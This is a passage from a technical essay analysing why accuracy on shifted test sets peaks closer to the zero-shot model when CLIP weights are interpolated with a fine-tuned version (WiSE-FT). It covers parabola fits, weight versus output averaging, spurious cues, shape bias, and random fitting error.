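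| Model | Gap on the shifted mean | ImageNet peak, predicted | ImageNet peak, observed | Shifted peak, predicted | Shifted peak, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | +0.4 | 0.87 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| ViT-H (JFT) | +4.5 | 0.92 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.62 | 0.60–0.70 |
| BASIC-M | −1.3 | 0.83 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| BASIC-L | −7.8 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.20 |

Seven of the eight predictions fall within the observed range, although some of the ranges are wide. The peaks on shifted data run from about 0.15 to 0.65 and follow the gap closely. The more fine-tuning helps on shifted data, the later the peak comes.

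The formula also works when the peak is close to the end of the path. On YTBB-Robust, a test set made from video frames, last-layer fine-tuning lowers accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5%, and the equal average gets 89.7%. The formula predicts a peak of 96.0% at α = 0.07. The best accuracy Wortsman and colleagues found on this path was also 96.0%.

The parabola fits much worse when most of a model's ability on a task comes from fine-tuning. On FMoW, a satellite-image task, fine-tuning raises in-distribution accuracy from 28.0% to 73.3%, and the equal average gets 73.0%. A parabola through these points would peak at 78.7%, but the best averaged model gets only 74.8%, so the real curve must be much flatter near the top.

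### Gaps matter more than rises

Either the gap or the rise could make a peak early, and the formula lets us separate their effects. For ViT-L with end-to-end fine-tuning, the predicted peaks are 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.40 on the shifted mean. If the shifted mean had ImageNet's rise but kept its own gap, its peak would be at 0.39. If it had ImageNet's gap but kept its own rise, its peak would be at 0.70. The corresponding figures for ViT-B/16 are 0.42 and 0.73. Nearly all of the distance between the two peaks therefore comes from the difference in endpoint gaps.

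For ViT-L, the gap varies much more across test sets than the rise does. The gap runs from −12.2 points on ImageNet-A to +9.6 on ImageNet, while the rise is between 5.0 and 5.9 points on every set except ImageNet-A, where it is 8.4. This larger rise moves the ImageNet-A peak towards the middle, so its predicted peak (0.32) comes later than that of ImageNet-R (0.27), even though fine-tuning lowers accuracy more on ImageNet-A.

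The rise matters more when we compare the two kinds of fine-tuning. For ViT-L, the ImageNet gap is about the same with last-layer fine-tuning (8.6 points) as with end-to-end fine-tuning (9.6), but the rise is only about half as large with last-layer fine-tuning, so a given gap moves the peak almost twice as far from the middle. This is why the last-layer ImageNet peaks are so close to the fine-tuned model and the two peaks are somewhat further apart in the last-layer sweeps.

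Varying the amount of training data tests the role of the gap without using shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer on 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 labelled pictures per category, for seven datasets. With one picture per category, the zero-shot model was more accurate than the fine-tuned one, and small values of α worked best. With more pictures, the fine-tuned model was more accurate, and larger values of α worked best. So an in-distribution peak can also be close to the zero-shot model if fine-tuning produces a less accurate model.

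### When the shifted-data peak comes first

We can find the order of the two peaks without assuming that the curves are parabolas. A concave curve rises until its peak and falls after it, so the order depends only on the slope of the shifted-data curve at the α where in-distribution accuracy is highest. If shifted accuracy is already falling there, its peak is at a smaller α. If it is still rising, its peak is at a larger α, and if it is level, the peaks coincide. The same rule applies to any two curves that each have a single peak.

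With parabolas we can also say how much fine-tuning would have to help on shifted data to prevent this. The slope of the shifted curve at α is its gap plus 4B(1 − 2α), where B is the rise on shifted data. Past the middle of the path the second part is negative, because moving further towards the fine-tuned model gives up some of the benefit of averaging. Shifted accuracy keeps rising at the in-distribution peak only if its gap is large enough to make up for this:

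A₁ − A₀ > 4B(2α − 1)

If the ImageNet peak for ViT-L is at 0.65, fine-tuning would have to raise mean accuracy on the shifted datasets by more than 7.1 points to reverse the order of the peaks. It lowers that mean by 4.7 points. On ImageNetV2 alone, fine-tuning would have to raise accuracy by more than 7.0 points and raises it by 6.3, so the ImageNetV2 and ImageNet peaks should be close together.

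The shifted-data peak can therefore come first even when fine-tuning improves accuracy on shifted data, as long as the improvement is below this threshold. For example, fine-tuning raises the ViT-H model's mean accuracy on the shifted sets from 65.3% to 69.8%, but the mean peaks at 72.5% at α = 0.60 to 0.70. It has fallen to 71.2% by α = 0.90, where ImageNet accuracy peaks. This order is likely when the in-distribution peak is well past the middle, because the shifted-data peak can then come as late only if the gain on shifted data, relative to the rise, is nearly as large as the gain in distribution.

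### What the formula leaves open

The formula takes the endpoint gaps as given, so it doesn't explain why fine-tuning helps on ImageNet and hurts on ImageNet-A. The same gaps could result if the model came to rely on features that are useful only for ImageNet, or if it fitted chance patterns in the training set. The formula also doesn't explain the rise in accuracy, because two models can disagree a great deal without their average being more accurate. Whether the average is more accurate depends on which model's prediction tends to prevail when they disagree.

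It also tends to place the peaks slightly too late for CLIP models fine-tuned end-to-end. The immediate reason is that the observed curves aren't symmetrical. A parabola rises equally far above the straight line at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, but ViT-L's ImageNet curve rises 5.2 points at 0.25 and only 3.2 at 0.75. On the shifted mean, it rises 5.0 and 4.3 points. ViT-B/16's curves also rise more on the zero-shot side, both on ImageNet and on the shifted mean.

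Multiplying the rise in the formula by 1 + c(1 − 2α), where c is a small positive number, models such a lean. It adds height on the zero-shot side and leaves the accuracies at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. Differentiating shows that peaks between about 0.21 and 0.79 then move to smaller values of α, while peaks outside this range move to larger ones. This fits two of the late observations in the tables, the ImageNet peaks of ALIGN and of ViT-B/16 with last-layer fine-tuning, whose curves also lean towards the zero-shot model.

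But this only restates the error as a property of the curves and doesn't explain why they lean. Averaging weights instead of outputs can't be the full reason, because ViT-B/16's curves also lean when only the last layer is fine-tuned, and in that case averaging weights is identical to averaging outputs. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuned model has larger scores, so even a small share of it has a strong effect.

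### From averaged outputs to averaged weights

So far the exact results apply only to averaged outputs, while most of the sweeps average weights. With last-layer fine-tuning, averaging weights is the same as averaging scores. With end-to-end fine-tuning, it is approximately the same if fine-tuning changes the network little enough. Wortsman and colleagues proved this under the assumption that the scores are a linear function of the weights along the path, which means that

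f(θ(α)) = f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(θ₀) contains the rate at which the scores change with each weight at the zero-shot model. At α = 1 the formula gives f(θ₁), so the last product without the α must equal f(θ₁) − f(θ₀). Substituting this gives (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁), a weighted average of the two models' scores.

They pointed to earlier evidence that this kind of linear approximation improves late in training, a phase that resembles fine-tuning. They also observed that the two averages differ in practice. The linear argument therefore suggests that averaging weights and averaging scores should give similar curves, but it weakens as fine-tuning moves the model further.

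In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues worked out the difference exactly. Let f″(τ) be the second derivative of the scores along the path at position τ, which measures how far they are from changing at a constant rate. The averaged scores minus the scores of the weight-averaged model are then

∫₀¹ w(τ) f″(τ) dτ, where w(τ) is the smaller of (1 − α)τ and α(1 − τ)

The function w is a triangle that is zero at both ends of the path and highest at τ = α, with area α(1 − α)/2. The toy network a·b·x from the first section shows how large the effect can be. As its weights move from a = b = 1 to a = b = −1, its output is (1 − 2τ)²x, whose second derivative in τ is always 8x. At α = 0.5 the triangle's area is 1/8, so the averaged output and the output of the network with averaged weights should differ by x. Computing them directly confirms this, since the first is x and the second is zero.

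If f″ is roughly constant, the difference between the two kinds of scores is proportional to α(1 − α), the same factor that multiplies the disagreement in L(α). Averaging weights may then mostly change how much the curve bends while leaving it close to a parabola, which could be why the accuracy formula works so well for weight averaging. The rise B is measured on the weight-averaged model, so it already includes any effect of the scores' curvature.

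### Comparing the two losses

*Model soups* also has an approximation for the difference in cross-entropy loss. Writing L_w for the loss with averaged weights and L_o for the loss with averaged scores, it is

L_w(α) − L_o(α) ≈ ½α(1 − α)[V − L_w″(α)]

L_w″ is the second derivative of the loss along the path. V is a form of disagreement. For each picture, we take the difference between the two models' scores for every category and compute its variance, giving each category the probability that the weight-averaged model assigns to it. V is the mean of these variances over all pictures. (The original formula also includes a factor that rescales the scores to make the model's confidence match its accuracy.)

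If the scores changed linearly along the path, L_w″ would equal V and the two losses would be the same. The bracket therefore compares how much the loss bends with how much it would bend from disagreement alone. If the loss bends more than disagreement alone would cause, averaging weights gives the lower loss. V is small when the two models are similar or when the averaged model is very confident.

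Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of models made from a small CLIP model, with α in steps of 0.1, on ImageNet and the five shifted sets. The fine-tuned models differed in learning rate, data augmentation or random seed. Only six pairs combined a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, which is the kind that matters here. By default, the starting models already had a last layer fitted to labelled data, so they may not have been true zero-shot models.

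With the highest learning rate excluded, the approximation correlated strongly with the measured differences in both loss and error, and it usually had the right sign. Without the rescaling, it predicted the difference in error much less well. Wortsman and colleagues did not expect the approximation to hold well at the highest learning rate, where the fine-tuned models were far from the starting weights.

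Direct comparisons of accuracy are consistent with this. For random pairs of fine-tuned models, Wortsman and colleagues found that weight averaging and output averaging performed similarly at low learning rates, but output averaging was better at high ones. Overall, output averaging was slightly better on ImageNet, and weight averaging was better on shifted data.

Another experiment in the same paper averages three models fine-tuned with different data augmentation. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, averaging weights beat averaging outputs by 1.6 points on shifted data. At a third of that learning rate, the advantage was 0.4 points. On ImageNet, the difference was at most 0.1 points in both cases. We would expect the smaller advantage at the lower learning rate if the linear argument holds better for models that have moved less.

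### Do the peaks keep their order?

None of these comparisons gives the positions of the peaks for a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version. In the original WiSE-FT paper, Wortsman and colleagues compared weight and score averaging for such a pair, with end-to-end fine-tuning at the higher of these two learning rates. They found a favourable trade-off with both kinds of averaging, but they plotted accuracy on shifted data against in-distribution accuracy, so the plot does not show the α at which each accuracy peaks.

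The sweeps by Zhu and colleagues are more useful here because they cover both methods for the same two models at the same values of α. However, Zhu and colleagues average probabilities, whereas the linear argument is about scores. The table lists some of their accuracies in percent.

| α | ImageNet, weights | ImageNet, probabilities | Shifted mean, weights | Shifted mean, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
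| 0.1 | 72.9 | 71.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| 0.3 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 61.8 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| 0.7 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 60.6 | 56.4 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 56.6 | 54.2 |

On ImageNet, weight averaging and output averaging differ by at most 1.3 points, and output averaging is better only at α = 0.4 and 0.5. On the shifted mean, weight averaging is better at every α between the endpoints, with the largest gap, 4.2 points, at α = 0.7.

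The parabola fits the weight averages much better than the probability averages, even though the decomposition is exact for the squared error of averaged probabilities. For weights, it predicts peaks at 0.74 on ImageNet and 0.42 on the shifted mean, close to the observed 0.7–0.8 and 0.4. For probabilities, it predicts 0.72 and 0.36, but the observed peaks are at 0.5 and 0.3. The ImageNet prediction for probabilities is probably so far off because the average switches abruptly to the fine-tuned model's answers around α = 0.5.

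These two sweeps can't show how much of the difference comes from averaging weights and how much from using probabilities instead of scores. A third sweep with averaged scores would separate the two effects. Under both methods, though, the shifted-data peak comes first, and the ordering condition holds because shifted accuracy is already falling when ImageNet accuracy peaks.

Accuracy on shifted data can peak closer to the zero-shot model even when the second model wasn't fine-tuned from it and the two models' weights can't be averaged. Wortsman and colleagues combined the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of two EfficientNets, which are image classifiers of a different design, trained separately. They report three mixtures for each, with the EfficientNet's share at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.75. Of these, ImageNet accuracy was highest at 0.75 and the shifted mean at 0.5 for both EfficientNets. With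 the smaller one, going from 0.5 to 0.75 raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.2% to 87.0% and lowered the shifted mean from 75.9% to 72.9%.

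## First explanation: the fine-tuned model relies on different features

Most of the distance between the two peaks comes from the endpoint gaps, so an explanation has to account for why fine-tuning helps so much more on ImageNet than on shifted data. One possibility is that the fine-tuned model relies more on cues, which are features that predict the label in the fine-tuning data but less well elsewhere. If a category usually appears against the same background in ImageNet, a model that learns the background will do better on ImageNet's test photographs, where the same pattern holds. The background is much less useful in ObjectNet, where backgrounds are random, so the fine-tuned model's advantage should shrink there and may become a disadvantage.

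### An example with two features

A small regression problem shows what this does to the peaks. The label y has mean 0 and variance 1, and a model can use two features:

- The stable feature is y plus noise of variance 1, on every dataset.
- The cue is a·y plus noise of variance 0.25. In the fine-tuning data a = 1, and on shifted data a is smaller.

The zero-shot model uses only the stable feature and multiplies it by 0.5, the weight with the lowest squared error. The fine-tuned model uses the best weights for a = 1, which are 1/6 on the stable feature and 2/3 on the cue. The cue gets four times as much weight because it has a quarter of the noise variance. Both models are linear in their weights, so averaging their weights is the same as averaging their outputs, and the formula for α* from the previous section applies exactly.

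The zero-shot model's loss is 0.5 whatever the value of a. The fine-tuned model's error consists of a part proportional to y, with coefficient 1/6 + 2a/3 − 1, and the noise that comes in with the two features. Its loss is therefore

L₁ = (5/6 − 2a/3)² + 5/36

and the disagreement between the models is

D = [(1 − 2a)² + 2]/9

Putting these into the formula gives α* = 3a/(4a² − 4a + 3).

| Strength of the cue, a | Zero-shot loss | Fine-tuned loss | Disagreement | Best α | Loss at the best α |
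|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuning data) | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.222 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.250 | 1/3 | 0.472 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.500 |

As the cue weakens, the peak moves towards the zero-shot model. At a = 0.5 the fine-tuned model is still the better of the two, but the best mixture already contains some of the zero-shot model. When the cue carries no information, any use of it only adds noise, and the zero-shot model is best on its own. (If the cue pointed the wrong way, the formula would give a negative α, a case that belongs with the failures of averaging.)

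The peak doesn't move at first, though. As a falls from 1 to 0.75, the fine-tuned model's loss rises from 0.167 to 0.25, but the best α stays at 1 because the gap and the disagreement shrink by about the same proportion. This resembles the sweeps in which accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet peaks together.

Cues can't explain why, with end-to-end fine-tuning, ImageNet accuracy peaks well before α = 1. In the example, the best α on the fine-tuning data is exactly 1 whatever the noise levels, because every model on the path is some weighting of the two features and the fine-tuned model is by construction the best weighting for a = 1. The same holds for a large network if fine-tuning finds the weights with the lowest in-distribution loss. Random fitting error is the obvious alternative explanation for the earlier peak, and the difference between minimising cross-entropy and maximising accuracy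 may also contribute.

With last-layer fine-tuning, the measured curves are much closer to the example, because only the shifted peak is clearly inside the path.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

In the example, the features are fixed and fine-tuning changes only their weights. End-to-end fine-tuning also changes the features themselves, which can reduce accuracy on shifted data even without a misleading cue. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer linear network, f(x) = vᵀBx, in which B extracts the features and v is the last layer. One linear rule gives the correct output for all inputs, in distribution or not, but the training inputs vary only in some directions.

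The gradient of the training loss with respect to the feature extractor B is zero in every direction in which the training inputs don't vary. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like those in the training set but not the features in other directions. The last layer adapts to the changed features, but on shifted data it is applied to features that didn't change with it.

A model with a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, that starts at b₁ = b₂ = 1 illustrates this. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and only x₁ varies in the training data. The pretrained feature is already perfect, so training only the last-layer weight v gives v = 1 and no error anywhere. If we instead start v at 0 and train everything with very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at −1 throughout training. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The fine-tuned model's output is then x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is perfect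 on the training distribution but wrong wherever x₂ varies.

A better starting point for the last layer reduces the distortion. If v starts at 0.8, the same calculation gives x₁ + 0.91x₂. This matters for the WiSE-FT path because Wortsman and colleagues start from the zero-shot last layer, whereas the theory assumes the last layer starts at zero or at random values. Before fine-tuning, the model with v = 0.8 outputs 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂, so fine-tuning improves it in both directions, and only the model with the retrained last layer does better. In this example, distortion makes fine-tuning less helpful on shifted data than it could have been, but doesn't make the fine-tuned model worse than the zero-shot one.

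Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten shifted test sets, using CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50s pretrained in various ways for the rest. The table gives mean accuracies in percent.

| Method | In distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then end-to-end | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the last layer gave better results than end-to-end fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, both close replications of the original test sets. The advantage also disappeared with a weaker pretrained network, whose features were poor. With that network, end-to-end fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on shifted pictures of animals, compared with 66% for last-layer training.

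Stopping sooner didn't solve the problem. When Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on shifted data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, end-to-end fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training only the last layer.

They also measured how far the features moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, a set of 17 animal categories whose shifted test pictures show other kinds of the same animals, the mean distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution pictures and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, and the difference is far larger than the measurement error. But they still moved almost 90% as far as the in-distribution features, whereas in the theory some of them wouldn't move at all. When fine-tuning began from a trained last layer, both distances were about 20 times smaller, as the theory predicts.

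Results across papers suggest that the starting point matters for CLIP as well. Kumar and colleagues' end-to-end ViT-B/16 gets 81.7% on ImageNet, 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A. The model that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned from the zero-shot last layer gets 81.3%, 65.6% and 36.7% on the same datasets. Other training settings differ between the two, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the last layer.

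Distortion isn't necessary for the mismatch, because the peaks are at least as far apart with last-layer fine-tuning, where the features can't change. Reweighting unchanged features, as in the two-feature example, is enough. Changes inside the encoder do seem to cause most of the harm on shifted data, since end-to-end fine-tuning lowers ViT-L's shifted mean much more than last-layer fine-tuning does. But distortion has the same limitation as cues. The fine-tuned network in the theory makes no in-distribution errors, so averaging can't improve its in-distribution accuracy.

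### Which features the CLIP models use

Neither argument shows that fine-tuned CLIP uses different features. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and their weight average using GradCAM, which draws a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affect a prediction. In their examples, the zero-shot and fine-tuned models respond to different parts, and the averaged model responds to more of the picture. These maps are illustrations, and they don't show whether a highlighted part is a stable feature or a cue. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell, on real data, whether and how much a model relies on each.

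Their quantitative test uses artificial pictures, each containing a digit and 32 coloured patches. In the training data, the colour of every patch predicts the digit perfectly. They trained two small networks from different random weights, blacked out one patch at a time and recorded how much the predictions changed. The networks depended on different patches, and the average of their outputs depended on a wider set. When the colours predicted the digit correctly only part of the time, the average was more accurate than either network, by about 6 points at one level of shift. When all 32 patches carried the same single cue, averaging did not improve accuracy. This is good evidence that networks can learn different cues from the same data. But neither network was pretrained, and they tested only an equal average, so we can infer little from this about where accuracy peaks.

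The theory in the same paper has more bearing on that. A picture has stable features, which always point to the correct category, and cues, each of which takes a random category's value with probability p on shifted data. A model adds up the features it has learned. If it has learned n_v stable features and n_s cues, its accuracy on shifted data increases with

[n_v + (1 − p)n_s]/√n_s

The ratio's numerator is the correct category's average lead over another category, and its denominator measures how much the cues make that lead vary. In an appendix to *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, the zero-shot model has two stable features and four cues, the fine-tuned model has one stable feature and six different cues, and p = 0.9. The ratio is 1.20 for the zero-shot model and 0.65 for the fine-tuned model (the paper gives 0.97, which doesn't follow from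 its formula). The equal average of the two models has the highest ratio, 1.27, so it does best on shifted data.

The paper stops at the equal average, but we can extend the calculation to any α. For averaged outputs, the ratio becomes

[2.4(1 − α) + 1.6α]/√[4(1 − α)² + 6α²]

This is highest at α ≈ 0.31, where it is 1.37. Lin and colleagues' version of weight averaging averages both the encoder and the last layer, so a feature that only the fine-tuned model has learned counts in proportion to α² rather than α, and the peak moves to 0.40. Both values are close to the peaks measured on shifted data for ViT-B/16, but only by coincidence, because the feature counts are illustrative. The useful result is that a fine-tuned model with more cues and fewer stable features produces a peak on the zero-shot side of the middle. The in-distribution peak again remains unexplained, because all cues hold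 in-distribution and every model in the theory is almost perfectly accurate there.

### Shape and texture

Researchers have more directly measured how models use one pair of features, shape and texture. Cue-conflict pictures combine the shape of one category with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes a model's shape bias as the number of pictures it assigns to the shape's category, divided by the number it assigns to either the shape's or the texture's category.

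*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that ViT-L/14@336, the CLIP model in the main WiSE-FT sweeps, had a shape bias of 59.8% before fine-tuning, compared with 32.1% for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The share of pictures classified by either shape or texture hardly changed (83.8% before, 82.8% after). These figures imply that answers based on shape fell from about 50% of all pictures to 27%, while answers based on texture rose from 34% to 56%. The fine-tuned version came from a public model library, not the WiSE-FT sweeps, but it shows how large the change can be.

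*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also found that shape bias weakens when CLIP models are fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning at a higher image resolution made the models more accurate on ImageNet and even more biased towards texture. We would expect this if part of the in-distribution gain comes from texture. ImageNet-Sketch and many of the pictures in ImageNet-R lack the textures of real objects, so relying more on texture should lower accuracy on both datasets, and end-to-end fine-tuning does lower it.

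However, the same paper found that fine-tuning with a contrastive loss preserves shape bias. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BASIC-L with such a loss, and its accuracy on shifted data has one of the earliest peaks in their results. This suggests that an early peak doesn't require a shift towards texture, although nobody seems to have measured BASIC-L's shape bias on this path.

Shape bias is also an imperfect measure. The method that transfers a texture onto a picture often carries over outlines from the object the texture came from, so some "texture" answers may depend on shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) showed that erasing the texture from the background of these pictures raises shape bias, even though the model and the object's outline stay the same. A fall from 60% to 32% on the same pictures is probably too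 large to be an artefact, but it doesn't measure how much shape information the model has lost.

### Between the two ends of the path

These figures cover only the ends of the path. A test of the explanation would measure reliance on background, texture or another cue at many values of α and compare the result with the accuracy curves. No such experiment seems to have been published for CLIP, including in 2025 and 2026. It would take little compute, since the averaged models need no further training. In the two-feature example, the weight on the cue is 2α/3, so it grows linearly with α, but a deep network's reliance on a cue may not.

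The closest experiment is in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small added box whose position indicated the label, then fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. They measured accuracy along the straight line between the old and new weights, on pictures with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box in place but the picture behind it swapped for another. The networks learn the cue in pretraining and fine-tuning is meant to remove it, which is the reverse of the ImageNet case.

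With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned networks mostly kept using the box and responded to the altered pictures much as the original network did. With a large learning rate, the fine-tuned network ignored the box, but an error barrier separated it from the original. So in these experiments, reliance on the box changed substantially only where averaging failed. CLIP seems to be different, because its shape bias can fall by almost half while the averaged models remain accurate. Lubana and colleagues allow for such cases, since they conjecture only that a barrier implies different features.

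### Zero-shot models use cues too

The Lubana result also raises an objection. If a model learns cues in pretraining that survive fine-tuning, it seems wrong to treat the zero-shot model as the one that uses stable features. There is plenty of evidence that CLIP has its own cues. The zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 has a shape bias of only 21%, lower than that of the fine-tuned ViT-L. On Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, *StarFT* (2025) reports a gap of 61.2 points between the zero-shot model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with a method designed to discourage cues, the gap was 49.9 points.

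Such differences can reflect confusion between similar categories as well as reliance on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 CLIP variants, attributes most of the failures on an earlier background test to this confusion. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resists misleading correlations better than linear classifiers do, but copes much worse with ambiguous category names and with writing in the picture.

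This explanation only requires the fine-tuned model to rely more than the zero-shot model on cues that hold in the fine-tuning data. The zero-shot model can use those cues too. Suppose the zero-shot model in the two-feature example learned from varied data in which the cue was weak, with a = 0.25. Its best weights are then 4/9 for the stable feature and 4/9 for the cue. The in-distribution peak is still at α = 1, but the peak on shifted data with a = 0.5 is at 0.37, compared with 0.75 when the zero-shot model ignored the cue. The peak is closer to the zero-shot model because using the cue moderately makes that model better on this shifted data.

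The explanation would be undermined if the zero-shot model relied on the relevant cue more than the fine-tuned model does. If we swap the two models in the last example, so that fine-tuning reduces the weight on the cue from 2/3 to 4/9, the peak on data without the cue is at α = 1. The Waterbirds figures may reflect such a case, although they come from a fine-tuning method designed to reduce reliance on the cue. For ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, the shape-bias measurements suggest that reliance on the cue increases.

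## Second explanation: overfitting to the fine-tuning set

Cues can explain why accuracy on shifted data peaks early, but not why ImageNet accuracy peaks well before α = 1 with end-to-end fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model seems worse than it could be even on the distribution it was fine-tuned on, and overfitting is an obvious possible cause.

"Overfitting" can mean two problems. A model can fit accidents of its training sample, such as a few mislabelled pictures. Another sample would contain different accidents, so this random fitting error lowers accuracy on every distribution, including the one the model was fine-tuned on. A model can also learn the dataset's conventions, such as how photographers framed the objects, or which label annotators chose when a picture showed two objects. Like cues, these conventions help on any test set that shares them, including a new sample collected in the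 same way, and may hurt on others.

### How random fitting error moves a peak

Suppose the fine-tuned model's output contains a random error with mean zero and variance v, independent of everything else. This error raises the fine-tuned model's loss from L₁ to L₁ + v. It also raises the disagreement from D to D + v, because the zero-shot model doesn't share it. The formula for the best mixing coefficient becomes

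α* = 1/2 + (L₀ − L₁ − v)/(2(D + v)) = [1/2 + (L₀ − L₁)/(2D)] × D/(D + v)

The expression in square brackets is the best α without random fitting error. The error therefore multiplies this α by D/(D + v), which moves every peak towards the zero-shot model.

The table adds an error of variance v = 0.1 to the earlier two-feature example.

| Strength of the cue, a | Best α without the error | D/(D + v) | Best α with the error |
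|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuning data) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |

The in-distribution peak now lies between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, so averaging helps even in distribution. The best average has a loss of 0.244 on the fine-tuning data, compared with 0.267 for the fine-tuned model.

However, the error doesn't push the two peaks apart. The distance between the peaks at a = 1 and a = 0.25 shrinks from 0.67 to 0.53. If v/D is the same on both datasets, both peaks move by the same factor, so peaks that coincided before still coincide. Random fitting error alone can separate the peaks only if it is larger, relative to the disagreement, on shifted data.

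In a linear model with uncorrelated features, a feature with variance t² on the test data adds d²t² to D and ut² to v, where d is the systematic change that fine-tuning makes to the feature's weight and u is the variance of the random error in that weight. Scaling up all the features equally leaves v/D unchanged. The ratio rises only if the shifted data vary relatively more in features where fine-tuning added mostly noise. Features that hardly vary in the training data are likely candidates, because their weights are hard to estimate.

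More training data should reduce the error. In ordinary linear regression, v is roughly proportional to 1/n for n training examples. With a tenth of the data, v in the example would be about 1, and the in-distribution peak would be at α = 0.25. This fits the last-layer experiments with one labelled picture per category, where small values of α worked best.

### Measuring the random part

We can measure some of this error by fine-tuning the same model many times. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training images and how they are randomly altered. They then averaged the weights of several fine-tuned models. The table gives accuracies in percent.

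| Fine-tuned models in the average | ImageNet | Mean of the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Averaging N models with independent errors should divide v by N. Two models should then give about half of the total improvement, and five models about four fifths. The measured shares are 60% and 86% on ImageNet, and 56% and 87% on the shifted sets. The seeds' effects therefore behave roughly like independent errors.

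Seed noise lowers accuracy by 2.5 points on shifted data but only 0.9 on ImageNet. This difference is in the right direction to separate the peaks, but it is small. In the WiSE-FT sweep of ViT-B/16, the fine-tuned model is 13.0 points more accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet and 4.3 points less accurate on average across the shifted datasets, a difference of 17.3 points. Removing seed noise of this size would reduce that 17.3-point difference by only 1.6 points.

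All 50 models were trained on the same images, so these figures leave out the error from the choice of training sample, which could be larger than the error they include. In last-layer fine-tuning, it should be nearly all of the error, since Wortsman and colleagues note that two last layers trained on the same data end up almost identical.

If accuracy follows a parabola, we can estimate how large the total error would have to be to explain the ImageNet peaks. An error that lowers the fine-tuned model's accuracy by u points reduces the endpoint gap by u and raises 4B by u. For the peak to be at α = 1 without the error, u would have to be about 7 points for ViT-B/16 and 6 for ViT-L with end-to-end fine-tuning. With last-layer fine-tuning, 2 and 1 points, respectively, would be enough. The last-layer figures are smaller, as expected, because there are far fewer weights to fit. But 7 points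 is a lot, since it would mean that ViT-B/16 could reach 88.6% on ImageNet instead of 81.3% if fine-tuning added no random error. Other factors, such as the scale of the two models' scores, probably also contribute to the early peak.

The geometry of the weights suggests a larger role for random error. Jang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models all lie at almost the same distance from their common centre, in nearly perpendicular directions, as independent random errors would in a space with so many dimensions. They also mapped ImageNet error on the plane through the pretrained weights, one fine-tuned model and the centre. The error was lowest near the centre, and another point on the fine-tuned model's WiSE-FT path had lower error than the model itself.

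From this they derived a rule for mixing the average of two fine-tuned models with the pretrained model, layer by layer. Let θ be the angle between the two models' changes from the pretrained weights. The fine-tuned share is then

2cos θ/(1 + cos θ)

Let m be the squared length of the change that the two models share, and s the squared length of each model's random error. Then cos θ = m/(m + s), and the rule simplifies to m/(m + s/2). This is the factor D/(D + v) in weight space, with the error halved because the rule averages two models. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) also uses the pretrained model as an anchor and describes *Model Stock* as the most closely related method. *Model Stock*'s rule depends only on the weights, so it gives the same share for every test set and can't explain why the peak differs between test sets.

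A sweep from the pretrained weights to the average of all 50 models could test whether seed noise keeps the ImageNet peak below α = 1. If so, the peak should move close to α = 1 in this sweep. Any remaining distance between the ImageNet and shifted-data peaks would need another explanation.

### A theory of overadaptation

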